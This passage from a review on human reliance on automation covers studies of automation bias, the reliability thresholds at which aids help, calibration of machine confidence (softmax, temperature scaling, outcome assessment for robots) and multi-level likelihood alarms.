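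A faulty machine can also reduce reliance on the good ones beside it. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, had 161 students supervise four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could accept a label or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. Three drones were always right. In one condition the fourth was right only 70% of the time, and students who knew nothing about the drones' accuracy trusted and checked all four about equally. They lost time checking the three perfect drones, but this was reasonable because they had no other way to tell which drones were perfect. Students who learned the accuracy figures beforehand and received feedback after each response gave more appropriate trust ratings, but were only slightly more accurate.

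### What moves people from one error to the other

The two sets of experiments differed in which option took the least effort. Participants who ignored the gauges were relying on the software by default, and checking it took attention away from the joystick. Participants looking for a soldier had to study the photograph anyway, so they already had their own answer and would have had to give it up to use the aid's instead. Much of what looks like excessive or insufficient trust could therefore be a preference for the easiest option. This remains a conjecture, because no experiment described here varied which option was easiest while keeping everything else the same. If it is right, a designer can predict from the task whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more likely, without knowing how much the operator trusts the system.

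Workload fits this explanation, because extra tasks make checking harder. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do, and the military aviators tested by Ranes and colleagues were more likely to switch automation on when busy, regardless of how much they said they trusted it. But in Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid rated the task as just as difficult as those without it did, and their joystick tracking was no better. People can evidently stop checking without feeling that they have gained any spare capacity.

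The evidence that greater reliability leads people to accept a machine rather than reject it is weaker than one might expect. Monitoring was about the same at both levels of constant reliability, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants did not increase their use of the aid enough as it improved. Changes in reliability had a much clearer effect than its level.

A machine's failure can push people sharply towards under-reliance, as the forecasting experiments found, and trust usually recovers slowly. Yet Skitka's students kept following the aid through twelve failures, probably in part because they did not notice many of them. In both flight simulations, an uncorrected gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so participants who missed a fault got no sign that they had. Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, showed people the model's errors. An operator who has stopped checking may therefore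 keep trusting a machine through many failures, then abruptly lose confidence at the first one with visible consequences. If so, a display that reports past failures could reduce over-reliance but also cause under-reliance.

Accountability appears to help only if people feel it. In Mosier and colleagues' study of pilots, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable. Similarly, students in Skitka's study who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

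Practice does not eliminate over-reliance. In a comparison described in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, pilots with about 440 hours of flying caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. A second hour with the same software also did not make the constant-reliability group more watchful. Practice with the machine may even contribute to over-reliance, because operators spend most of it watching the machine succeed.

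### How unreliable is too unreliable?

Skitka's figures give a rough estimate of how reliable an aid must be to improve accuracy overall. Her students were about 13 percentage points more accurate with the aid than without it when it was right, and about 52 points less accurate when it failed. If people used a less reliable aid in the same way, the gains and losses would balance at a reliability of 80%. They would probably follow a less reliable aid less often, which would lower that figure.

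Wickens and Dixon (2007) made the best-known estimate by pooling earlier experiments. They found that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one when the aid was less than about 70% reliable. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, describe the method as an informal meta-analysis and count sixteen studies that met its criteria. Each study had to include a comparison condition with no aid, and participants had to have all the raw information that the aid had and know that it could err.

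People who have all the raw information can ignore the aid, so if it makes them worse off, they are attending to it or agreeing with it when they should not. The 70% figure therefore reflects people's behaviour as much as the machine's reliability. For someone who has no other information, an aid that is right 65% of the time could be well worth having.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using twelve studies. They found a crossover at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. That interval is compatible with both the earlier estimate and a limit of 50%. Bartlett and McCarley's 60% aid, which neither helped nor harmed on average, lies well within it. The data showed no reliable relationship between human performance and the aid's hit rate, its false-alarm rate or the share of its alerts that were valid. A single reliability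 figure combines false alarms with misses, which may affect compliance differently.

Any such limit has a more basic problem, because measured reliability depends on which cases are counted. The same report illustrates this with software that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close to each other. The software's reliability was above the whole confidence interval if the count included many pairs of aircraft that were never in danger and that it correctly did not flag, and below the whole interval if the count included none of them. Suppose, for example, that software gives 40 valid alerts and 40 false ones and misses 20 conflicts. It is right in 40% of those 100 cases. If the count also includes 900 pairs for which it correctly gave no alert, it is right in 94% of cases, although the controller sees the same alerts. Before applying the 70% limit, a designer has to decide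 which cases the operator would have had to think about.

### More automation and worse failures

How badly people cope when an aid fails depends on more than its reliability. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages, or does more within a stage.

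Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and correlated the ranks with the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51), but also with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29) and worse performance when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). The evidence for better routine performance is much firmer than the evidence for worse performance after breakdowns. They used one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and the result for breakdowns had a p-value of 0.031. A two-tailed test would double that to 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

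The drawbacks appeared most likely when a machine went from analysing information to choosing actions. This tentatively suggests that displaying the machine's condition or confidence is safer than telling the operator what to do, but the experiments in the meta-analysis mostly compared machines rather than displays.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use data from these laboratory experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex technological systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable, so researchers should build up knowledge by studying those workplaces directly. Their objection is strongest for places like control rooms, where many automatic systems interact, and weaker for a single alarm or a drone's target labels, which resemble the laboratory tasks quite closely.

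Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed. Some had found that drivers glanced away from the road markedly more when the automation was on, but the findings overall were mixed. Some had also found that partial automation led to a poor level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

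### Students, short sessions and rare failures

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers, lasted an hour or two, and included many failures. Missing a gauge in a simulation harmed nobody. Professionals might check more than these volunteers because they have training, responsibility and much more to lose, or less because they have seen the machine work correctly for years. Pilots still made errors in the study by Mosier and colleagues, so professional training does not remove the problem, but this does not show that pilots make such errors as often as students do.

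The frequency of failures is a harder problem. In the gauge experiment, the software missed between two and seven malfunctions every ten minutes. If it had missed only one in 10,000, a participant who faced sixteen malfunctions every ten minutes would have waited more than 100 hours on average for the first miss. A two-hour session would have had about a 2% chance of including a miss, and the experimenters would have needed about 5,000 participants to observe 100 misses.

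Experimenters either make failures common, which teaches participants to expect them, or stage a single failure after a long run of success. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, a range their experiment did not cover. Over-reliance is probably worse in that range, because people who almost never see a failure have little reason to look for one. This is an extrapolation that the experiment does not directly support, since monitoring was similar at 56% and 87.5% reliability.

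Experiments that stage a single failure are closer to real work than those with frequent failures. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after repeated correct operation, and compared wrong advice with missing advice. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft and failed near the end of the session. Fewer controllers noticed the conflict it missed than when they worked without the device. This is some of the best evidence that over-reliance occurs among professionals as well as students, and when failures are rare.

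An experiment on first failures yields only one observation per participant, because a first failure can surprise each person only once. With twelve people in each of two groups, eight might catch the failure with one display and four with the other. If the displays were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. An experiment of that size therefore cannot settle which display is better for rare failures, even if the failure is realistic.

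Short sessions also cannot test whether operators lose their manual skills after years of monitoring a machine, which was Bainbridge's worry. In another of the 1992 experiments, people alternated between manual and automatic control every ten minutes, and their manual performance did not suffer when they took over again, but ten minutes is too short for skills to fade. Short sessions may exaggerate under-reliance too. Someone who rejects a forecasting model after seeing a few errors has had little chance to see how rarely it errs, while an operator who has to work with a machine every day will see it succeed even if they distrust it.

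## How a machine computes its confidence and compares it with a threshold

A display can show a machine's confidence in its verdict only if the machine can compute it. Software that labels vehicles as friendly or enemy already produces a number that looks like a probability but is often misleading. A machine that carries out a task lasting several minutes usually has no such number and has to estimate its chances of success, for example by simulating the task.

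### Confidence in a single answer

This kind of labelling software is a classifier, today usually a neural network. It computes a score for each possible label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If "enemy" scores 3 and "friendly" scores 0, softmax gives "enemy" 95%.

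This calculation does not guarantee that the software is right in 95% of such cases. Training rewards a network for assigning a high probability to the correct label of each training example. Once the network labels nearly all of them correctly, it can still improve its training result by making its scores more extreme, and it is then just as confident when it mislabels new examples. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the large image classifiers of the time were typically overconfident, while a much smaller network of an older design was fairly well calibrated.

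A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers group cases by confidence, find the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose software assigns 95% confidence to 60 cases and gets 51 right (85%), and assigns 70% confidence to 40 cases and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, and the expected calibration error is 8 percentage points.

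A machine can achieve an expected calibration error of zero by always stating its average success rate. The Brier score, by contrast, is better when the stated probabilities are more informative. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. A machine that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.090. The machine in the earlier example, which accurately stated 0.99 in half its cases and 0.81 in the rest, scores 0.082, though its expected calibration error is also zero.

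Guo and colleagues' preferred remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number, the temperature, before applying softmax. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of examples they kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, the scores of 3 and 0 become 1.5 and 0, and the confidence in "enemy" falls from 95% to 82%. An operator who should rely on the software only above 85% would now check this case. But temperature scaling never changes the chosen label. With only two labels, it also leaves the cases in the same order from most to least certain, so right and wrong answers that had equal confidence before the correction still do afterwards.

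Two other remedies add new information. One is an ensemble, in which engineers train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. These probabilities tend to be similar for familiar cases and may differ for unfamiliar ones. If three networks assign "enemy" probabilities of 98%, 95% and 41%, the average is 78%. The system has to run three networks instead of one.

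Corbière and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, instead trained a second network to estimate the probability the first had assigned to the correct label. A second network can learn to recognize difficult cases, but it needs examples of the first network's errors, and an accurate classifier makes few errors on its training examples.

All these methods work best when new cases resemble the old ones. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on increasingly altered data. Calibration worsened as the alterations grew. Ensembles generally held up best, and a temperature chosen on the original data helped much less.

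Later work has extended these ideas to new kinds of machine, but that dependence remains in 2026. Training a language model only on whether its final answer is right rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) added a Brier score to the training reward and improved calibration without losing accuracy. For machines that carry out tasks, *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* describes work by Guyer and Dietterich using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error margins from past prediction errors. Their method estimates the probability that a machine's total score will fall within a range the user has chosen. The margins are reliable only if future errors resemble past ones.

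### Five factors behind a machine's confidence

An autonomous vehicle may label an obstacle correctly and still fail to reach its destination because its plan is poor, its map is out of date, or it is pursuing the wrong goal. Hutchins and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "machine self-confidence" for indicators that show operators such weaknesses, but designers had to set the values by hand. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* sets out a framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, that divides confidence into five factors and is intended to let the machine compute the values itself.

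| Factor | Question | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome assessment** | Are the likely results good enough for the user? | Computable where the machine can simulate the task |
| **Solver quality** | How good is the machine's plan compared with one from a trusted planner? | Computable; tested in simulation |
| **Model quality** | Does the machine's model of the world match what it observes? | Computable once there are observations to compare |
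| **Alignment with user intent** | Has the machine translated the user's wishes into the right goals? | Partly; there is no established test of whether the model covers everything relevant |
| **Past experience** | How have this machine and similar ones done on similar tasks? | Largely a proposal |

The running example is a delivery truck that has to cross a road network before a motorcycle gang catches it. The software measures solver quality by comparing the expected results of its own plan with those of a slower but more thorough planner. The thorough planner is too slow to run on the truck, so a separate model, trained in advance on 341 random road networks, estimates how well that planner would have done.

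A planner's quality depends on the task. On a network of 13 junctions, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well as the trusted planner, which looked nine ahead. On a network of 45 junctions, where the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, only those looking 22 and 28 ahead matched it. A planner looking one move ahead came closer to the trusted planner than those looking between four and 19 ahead. The suggested reason is that the planners with the longer lookahead detected enough danger to wait, which lost them points.

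An operator who sees only one factor can misread it. In one simulation, the truck had not finished computing its plan, and every simulated run ended with a negative total. The outcome assessment correctly gave the lowest possible score. An operator who saw only that score might have cancelled the delivery as hopeless, although a finished plan did much better on the same roads. A low solver-quality score beside it would have suggested that the plan was the problem. One proposal is to summarize the five factors by showing the lowest score. This would prevent a good score from hiding a bad one, but it would not identify the cause unless the display also named the factor.

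### How outcome assessment works

Outcome assessment has four steps:

1. The user chooses a result to measure, such as total points or completion time, and sets a standard for it.
2. The machine simulates the task many times, following its current plan, and records the result of each run.
3. It adds up the margins by which runs beat the standard and divides by the total number of runs. This gives the upper partial moment, U. The margins by which runs fall short give the lower partial moment, L, in the same way.
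4. It converts the ratio of U to L into a score from −1 to 1.

In its simplest form, the formula in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* is

score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The full version raises U and L to a power k, which controls how sensitive the score is when U and L are nearly equal. The score is 1 if every run beats the standard, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance.

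The truck loses 100 points for each step it takes, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 if it reaches its destination. To meet a standard of zero, the truck must therefore arrive uncaught within about ten steps. In 10,000 simulated runs on one map, the truck was caught slightly more often than it arrived, and the score was negative. The truck was following the best possible plan, so the low score reflected the difficulty of the task.

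Raising the standard lowers U and raises L, as an invented example shows. Suppose a machine simulates a task 100 times, and 80 runs end at +60 points and 20 at −100. With the standard at 0, the successful runs exceed it by 60 points and the failures fall short by 100, so U is 0.8 × 60 = 48 and L is 0.2 × 100 = 20. With the standard at +50, the successful runs exceed it by only 10 points and the failures fall short by 150, so U falls to 8 and L rises to 30.

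| Standard | Runs that beat it | U | L | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 48 | 20 | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| 28 | 80% | 25.6 | 25.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 80% | 8 | 30 | 0.27 | −0.58 |

The report changes from favourable to unfavourable even though the machine, its plan, the simulated results and the share of runs that beat the standard all stay the same. An operator who read −0.58 as a low chance of success would be wrong, because four runs in five still succeed.

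The score changes sign when the standard is 28 because that is the average result of the 100 runs. U minus L equals the average result minus the standard, so the score is positive exactly when the machine is expected to beat the standard on average. If an operator would average 35 points by hand and the drawbacks of intervening are equivalent to losing 10 points, a sensible standard is therefore 25. A positive score then means that letting the machine act has the better expected result once those drawbacks are counted, in line with the rule for relying on a machine.

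The score is hard to interpret beyond its sign. Suppose another machine gains 240 points in 20% of runs and loses 25 in the other 80%. With the standard at 0, U is again 48 and L is again 20, so it also scores 0.41. The first machine usually succeeds but has severe failures, while the second usually fails slightly but occasionally does very well. An operator might reasonably want to treat them differently, especially if a loss of 100 points means a wrecked vehicle.

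A simpler version of the measure, the Omega ratio, ignores the margins and divides the number of runs that beat the standard by the number that fall short. For the first machine, the ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, and the same conversion gives a score of 0.6. Adding 1 to this score and halving the result gives the 80% chance of success. A display based on this version could show 80%, which an observer could check for confidence calibration. The Omega ratio suits tasks in which the machine either succeeds or fails, but it doesn't distinguish falling just short from falling far short.

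The score also depends on how many runs the machine simulates. If a machine fails once in 100 attempts, a sample of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no failures. L is then zero and the score is exactly 1, which means total confidence in the framework's terms. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, the machine would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of recording at least one. A short simulation is therefore most likely to miss rare failures, which are the ones operators are least prepared for. A display could reduce this danger by showing the number of runs beside the score, or by capping the score when the sample is small.

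### Updating the report during the task

A confidence report computed before the task begins can go out of date. In the vehicle study by Conlon and colleagues, the robot reported its confidence once, in advance. They noted that in a longer task, an old report could lead the operator to push the robot beyond its limits. The machine could repeat the simulation every second, but this would waste computing time when nothing had changed.

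Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, propose a check that determines when a robot should reassess its confidence and takes less computation than the reassessment itself. Before setting off, the robot simulates the task, reports its confidence and stores its predicted position for each moment. As it drives, it compares its actual position with the stored prediction. If the difference is surprising enough, it simulates the rest of the task from its current position and reports its confidence again.

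A robot can measure how surprising an observation is with the surprise index, the total probability of all results less likely than the one that occurred. The index runs from 0 for the most surprising observation to 1 for the least. Suppose the robot is expected to have travelled 10 metres after 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The index is 0.62 if it has travelled 9.5 metres and 0.05 if it has travelled 8 metres. The robot computes the index separately for each coordinate of its position and acts on the lowest value.

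This adds a second threshold. The user's standard determines what counts as a good result, and the surprise threshold determines when the robot checks again. The robot never checks again if the surprise threshold is 0, and does so at practically every step if it is 1. Even with a perfect model, a threshold of 0.05 would trigger a needless check on 5% of comparisons of one measurement and about 14% of comparisons of three independent measurements. If each check produced a new message for the operator, setting the surprise threshold would involve the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as setting any other alarm.

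The researchers tried seven thresholds in simulation, on a route with a patch of rough ground and then a wall, neither of which was in the robot's initial model. To meet the standard, the robot had to finish within 60 seconds of driving. Higher thresholds brought its reports closer to those it would have given by reassessing at every step (threshold and error had a correlation of −0.75), but took more computing time (a correlation of 0.86). Comparing a position with its prediction took 0.003 seconds on average, while a new simulation of just ten runs took about 46 seconds.

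That delay is a serious obstacle to practical use. The researchers did not count assessment time as driving time, so a report could take 46 seconds to compute without using any of the 60-second limit. A ground robot can stop and wait for the result, but an aircraft in trouble may not be able to. The measure of accuracy is also limited, because it compared the triggered reports with the robot's own more frequent assessments. It shows that the trigger can keep the reports up to date with the model with less computation, but not that the model's estimates of the robot's chances were correct.

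The surprise check gave similar results on a real robot in a laboratory. The robot drove over sandbags or met a cardboard box in its path, with twenty runs in each condition. Its observations matched its predictions less closely when its model omitted the sandbags or box than when the model included the sandbags. The researchers also demonstrated a handover in which the supervisor drove the robot around an obstacle, but one of the researchers acted as the supervisor, so the demonstration gives no evidence about how operators would respond.

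An earlier test did check whether updating confidence improved results, although the machine, not an operator, used the confidence. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, had a simulated robot deliver cargo to whichever of three destinations gave it the highest confidence. Craters could damage the robot, and dust interfered with its sensors and movement. It attempted 100 deliveries in each condition. When the obstacles stayed where the map showed them, assessing confidence once worked as well as updating it, and both beat choosing a destination at random. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, the robot made more deliveries if it updated its confidence than if it relied on its first assessment.

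The 2023 robot monitored the area within sensor range for unexpected numbers of craters and dust zones, so it could reassess its confidence before reaching them. A robot that monitors only its position can reassess only after it has slowed down or gone off course. In another 200 runs, the robot's confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them. An operator could therefore use the updates to decide when to return control to a robot as well as when to take over.

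### When the machine has learned its model

In these tests, the robot could simulate itself because its designers had built the simulator. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) applied outcome assessment to a small uncrewed aircraft that had to learn how its actions affected its flight. They were thinking of operators with little training, such as soldiers who need only ten days of instruction to fly the small Raven drone and may not know how it behaves in poor weather.

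The aircraft first flew at random in simulation to collect examples. A neural network then learned from these to predict a range of possible next states from the current state and action. To plan, the software tried random sequences of actions in this learned model, ranked them with a scoring rule, carried out the first action of the top-ranked sequence, then planned again. The same model supplied the simulated missions for the confidence report, so the aircraft did not need a separate simulator.

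The researchers tested the assessment on a simulated surveillance mission with several targets and randomly varying wind, extending earlier work with a single target. They report that it captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the outcomes that mattered for the mission. This is encouraging because many newer machines learn their behaviour instead of following a model written by an engineer. But a learned model can be wrong in ways its designers did not choose and may not notice, and the aircraft uses the same model to select its actions and to judge them. If the network underestimates the effect of a strong crosswind, the aircraft may choose a bad route and report high confidence in it.

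### Checking the assumptions directly

Gautam, Cao and colleagues developed assumption-alignment tracking, in which the designer lists the assumptions that a machine's software depends on and writes a check for each. The delivery truck's software might assume that the truck fits on every road, that its position sensor is accurate and that its processor stays cool enough to work at full speed. The machine runs the checks during the task and records which assumptions hold.

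This can reveal the cause of a problem sooner than a forecast of the outcome would. An overheating processor may not affect the truck's position for some time, so a surprise check on position would miss it at first. The message "Position sensor unreliable" is also more useful to an operator deciding what to do than a confidence score that has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* objects that checking all of a complex machine's many assumptions could take more computing than the task itself, and that no designer can list them all or know in advance which will matter. It also notes that a broken assumption may change the odds of success without settling the result, as when the truck's sensors fail but the gang's motorcycles break down. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* adds that detecting a departure from the design assumptions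 does not predict whether the task will still succeed.

These objections are strongest against a display that only lists broken assumptions. A designer with records of earlier runs could learn which broken assumptions usually preceded failure and use them to estimate the chance of success. The approaches can also be combined, so that a failed check triggers a new simulation and the display gives both the revised chance of success and the failed assumption. Checking every assumption would still take a lot of work, so the designer would have to choose a few to monitor.

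### Testing the figure against results

To find out whether a machine's confidence figure tracks its success, researchers need to compare the figure with the results when it attempts the task. Acharya, Ahmed and colleagues did this in three studies, using the Brier score for outcome assessments expressed as probabilities. A truck that reports a 90% chance of avoiding a gang but escapes only 60% of the time will score worse than one that correctly reports 60%, even though both escape equally often. The measures in a US defence research programme on machines that assess their own competence included the accuracy of the machine's predictions, whether its assessment covered everything that affected performance, and whether it kept to the level it had stated.

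The source of the test results matters as much as the measure used to score the forecasts. If researchers test the machine's forecasts in the same simulator that produced them, a good Brier score shows only that the calculation works and the sample is large enough. Tests in a different simulator, or with a real machine, can also reveal errors in the model. Even then, a study's results apply only to the conditions it covered, so a good score on dry ground doesn't show that the machine's confidence is accurate on ice.

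No test of this kind can show whether operators will use the figure well. Only trials with people can do that.

### Conditions outside the model

Computed confidence is least reliable when the machine encounters something its model leaves out. The surprise check can help, because the machine can detect that it has travelled less far than predicted without recognising ice. But the check covers only the quantities the designer chose to monitor. A robot that compares its position with its predictions would not react to a battery draining too fast until the robot slowed down. In the 2024 experiments, the designers set a minimum spread for the robot's predictions so that an overconfident model would not make every small deviation count as a surprise. A wide spread also makes small but real signs of trouble harder to detect.

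A machine can detect a surprise without identifying what has changed. The robots in the 2023 and 2024 tests could sense the new obstacles and add them to their models before simulating again. In the laboratory, printed tags on the obstacles identified them to the robot. A robot on ice that it cannot recognise would have nothing to add. It would detect that it was behind schedule and simulate the rest of the route from its current position, but with the grip of dry ground. The new report could be almost as favourable as the old one. A second later the robot would be behind again, and it could keep issuing favourable reports until it slid off the road.

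An operator who saw only the confidence score would be reassured each time. Repeated surprises that a new simulation fails to resolve are strong evidence that the model is wrong, so the display should show them separately and stop presenting the score as current. The software could, for example, withdraw the score after three surprises in a row that the updated model had not predicted. None of the tests described here tried such a rule, and the right number of surprises would depend on how often the model triggers needless checks in ordinary conditions.

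## Experiments with alarms that state how likely they are to be right

If danger is rare, even a sensitive alarm is usually wrong when it sounds. Suppose 2% of cases are dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 95% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 cases, it sounds in 190 of the 200 dangerous ones and 490 of the 9,800 safe ones. Only 190 of its 680 alerts, or 28%, are correct. This share is the alarm's positive predictive value. Its negative predictive value, the share of silent cases that are safe, is 99.9%.

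The chance that an alarm is real can be much lower than the 95% hit rate, though the two are easily confused. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner with the same two rates. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are real. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of dangerous and safe bags would find that 95% of its alarms were real, and might not understand why security officers later ignored them.

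### False alarms, misses and the cry-wolf effect

The table shows how raising the threshold in the first example reduces false alarms but increases misses, while the alarm's sensitivity stays the same (a d′ of 3.3).

| False-alarm rate | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199 | 1 | 1,960 | 9% |
| 5% | 190 | 10 | 490 | 28% |
| 1% | 166 | 34 | 98 | 63% |
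| 0.1% | 116 | 84 | 10 | 92% |

Designers often choose a low threshold so that the alarm misses almost nothing, but this also produces more false alarms. When fewer than half of the alarms are real, people tend to respond more slowly or stop responding altogether, according to the summary by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

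In some experiments, people who could not check whether an alarm was real responded to about the same percentage of alarms as were real. In the example, where 28% of alarms are real, an operator who responded to a random 28% of them would catch only 53 of the 200 dangers. If the threshold were raised to give a 1% false-alarm rate, an operator with the same habit would catch 105. A higher threshold can therefore help operators catch more dangers, even though the alarm misses more. The advantage shrinks if operators can look for themselves before deciding.

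Responding to an alarm is called compliance. Leaving something unchecked because no alarm has sounded is dependence on silence, and many papers use the word "reliance" only for this. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that compliance without checking rose with the positive predictive value, while dependence on silence rose with the negative predictive value. A low alarm threshold therefore tends to weaken compliance, and a high one tends to weaken dependence on silence.

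Some earlier studies suggested that false alarms harm an operator's performance more than misses do. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, found no evidence of this in a simulated baggage-screening task with a 95% reliable aid, so the effect may not be general.

### Adding levels to the alarm

If the alarm in the example were a likelihood alarm with thresholds at both the 5% and the 0.1% false-alarm rates, it would give 126 upper-level alerts, 92% of them real, and 554 lower-level alerts, 13% of them real. An operator with little time could respond to the upper-level alerts first.

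In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people perform a tracking task while monitoring four numbers for signs of a signal. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to the load on it. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found the benefits of likelihood information particularly noticeable under high workload. They suggest that people given this information may respond to fewer alarms overall, but that more of those responses will be to real ones.

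Wiczorek and colleagues studied how many levels an alarm should have. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students calculated orders while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. After an alert, participants had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. They had practised with the system and knew how often each kind of alert was right. The study compared three alarm systems, which each gave 68 alerts and differed only in how they divided those alerts into levels.

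| System | Alert colour | Number of alerts | Alerts that were real | Alerts people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binary** | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| **Three-stage** | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| **Four-stage** | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

People made significantly fewer wrong decisions with the three-stage alarm than with the binary one, and fewer still with the four-stage one. The response counts imply about 35 errors with the binary alarm, 22 with three stages and 18 with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Neither the number of missed faults nor performance on the ordering task differed significantly between the alarms.

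Participants lost the same number of points for a needless repair as for a missed fault, so the best policy was to act only on alerts that were more likely to be real than false. With the binary alarm, that meant ignoring every alert and making 29 errors. With either of the other systems, it led to about 17 errors, so the fourth stage gave no advantage to someone who followed the policy perfectly. It seems to have helped participants because they acted on almost a quarter of the yellow alerts when 29% of them were real, but on hardly any when 18% were.

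Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the four stages as two, acting on red and amber and ignoring yellow. A binary alarm with its threshold at the bottom of the amber range would have given 34 alerts, 68% of them real. Someone who acted on every alert would also have made about 17 errors. The benefit may therefore have come from a better-placed threshold rather than from the extra levels.

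About half of the real faults in the three-stage condition produced only a yellow alert, and people ignored most of those alerts. Ignoring them was sensible in this experiment because the penalties were equal, but it could be disastrous in a plant where a missed fault causes an explosion.

Wiczorek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same simulation, in which people responded to about 70% of a binary alarm's alerts. With a three-stage alarm, people responded to 99% of the upper-level alerts and 31% of the lower-level ones. Overall, they responded to only 47% of the three-stage alarm's alerts, so they ignored more alerts in total, but mostly the ones most likely to be false. Performance on the other task did improve in that experiment.

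*Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) studied how trust changed from moment to moment. According to Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016), which described the work while it was in progress, participants kept four simulated drones flying level while searching the drones' photographs for threats, with help from either a binary or a likelihood alarm. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), which used data from what appears to be the same experiment, adds that the detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable and that participants rated their trust after each trial.

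Yang and colleagues observed that greater transparency "may mitigate" the cry-wolf effect. Wiczorek and Manzey had suggested that an alert labelled "possible danger" may damage trust less than a false "danger", because it does not look like a mistake when there is no danger. But people can keep trusting an alarm without choosing better moments to check the photographs, so the trust result supports likelihood alarms less directly than a change in checking would. Yang and colleagues also found that trust stabilised with repeated use, and that the average of ratings across the session measured it better than a single rating at the end. A final questionnaire could miss a temporary loss of trust after a run of false alarms.

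### Which figure to show

Du and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an alarm's record. Their 60 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while a detector searched drone photographs for a person. Participants could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. Each trial lasted ten seconds and was worth up to ten points for tracking and five for detection. A threat was present in 30% of trials.

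One group saw the detector's overall share of correct answers. A second saw its two predictive values, and a third saw its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (the share of safe cases in which it stayed silent). Everyone practised calculating their group's figures, then worked with a less reliable and a more reliable detector.

| Figure shown | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector | Silences left unchecked | Average total score |
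|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall success** | 74% | 90% | 47% and 80% | 10.6 and 12.2 |
| **Predictive values (alarms, silences)** | 54%, 92% | 78%, 97% | 84% and 91% | 11.0 and 12.2 |
| **Hit rate, correct-rejection rate** | 87%, 69% | 93%, 89% | 38% and 60% | 9.9 and 11.4 |

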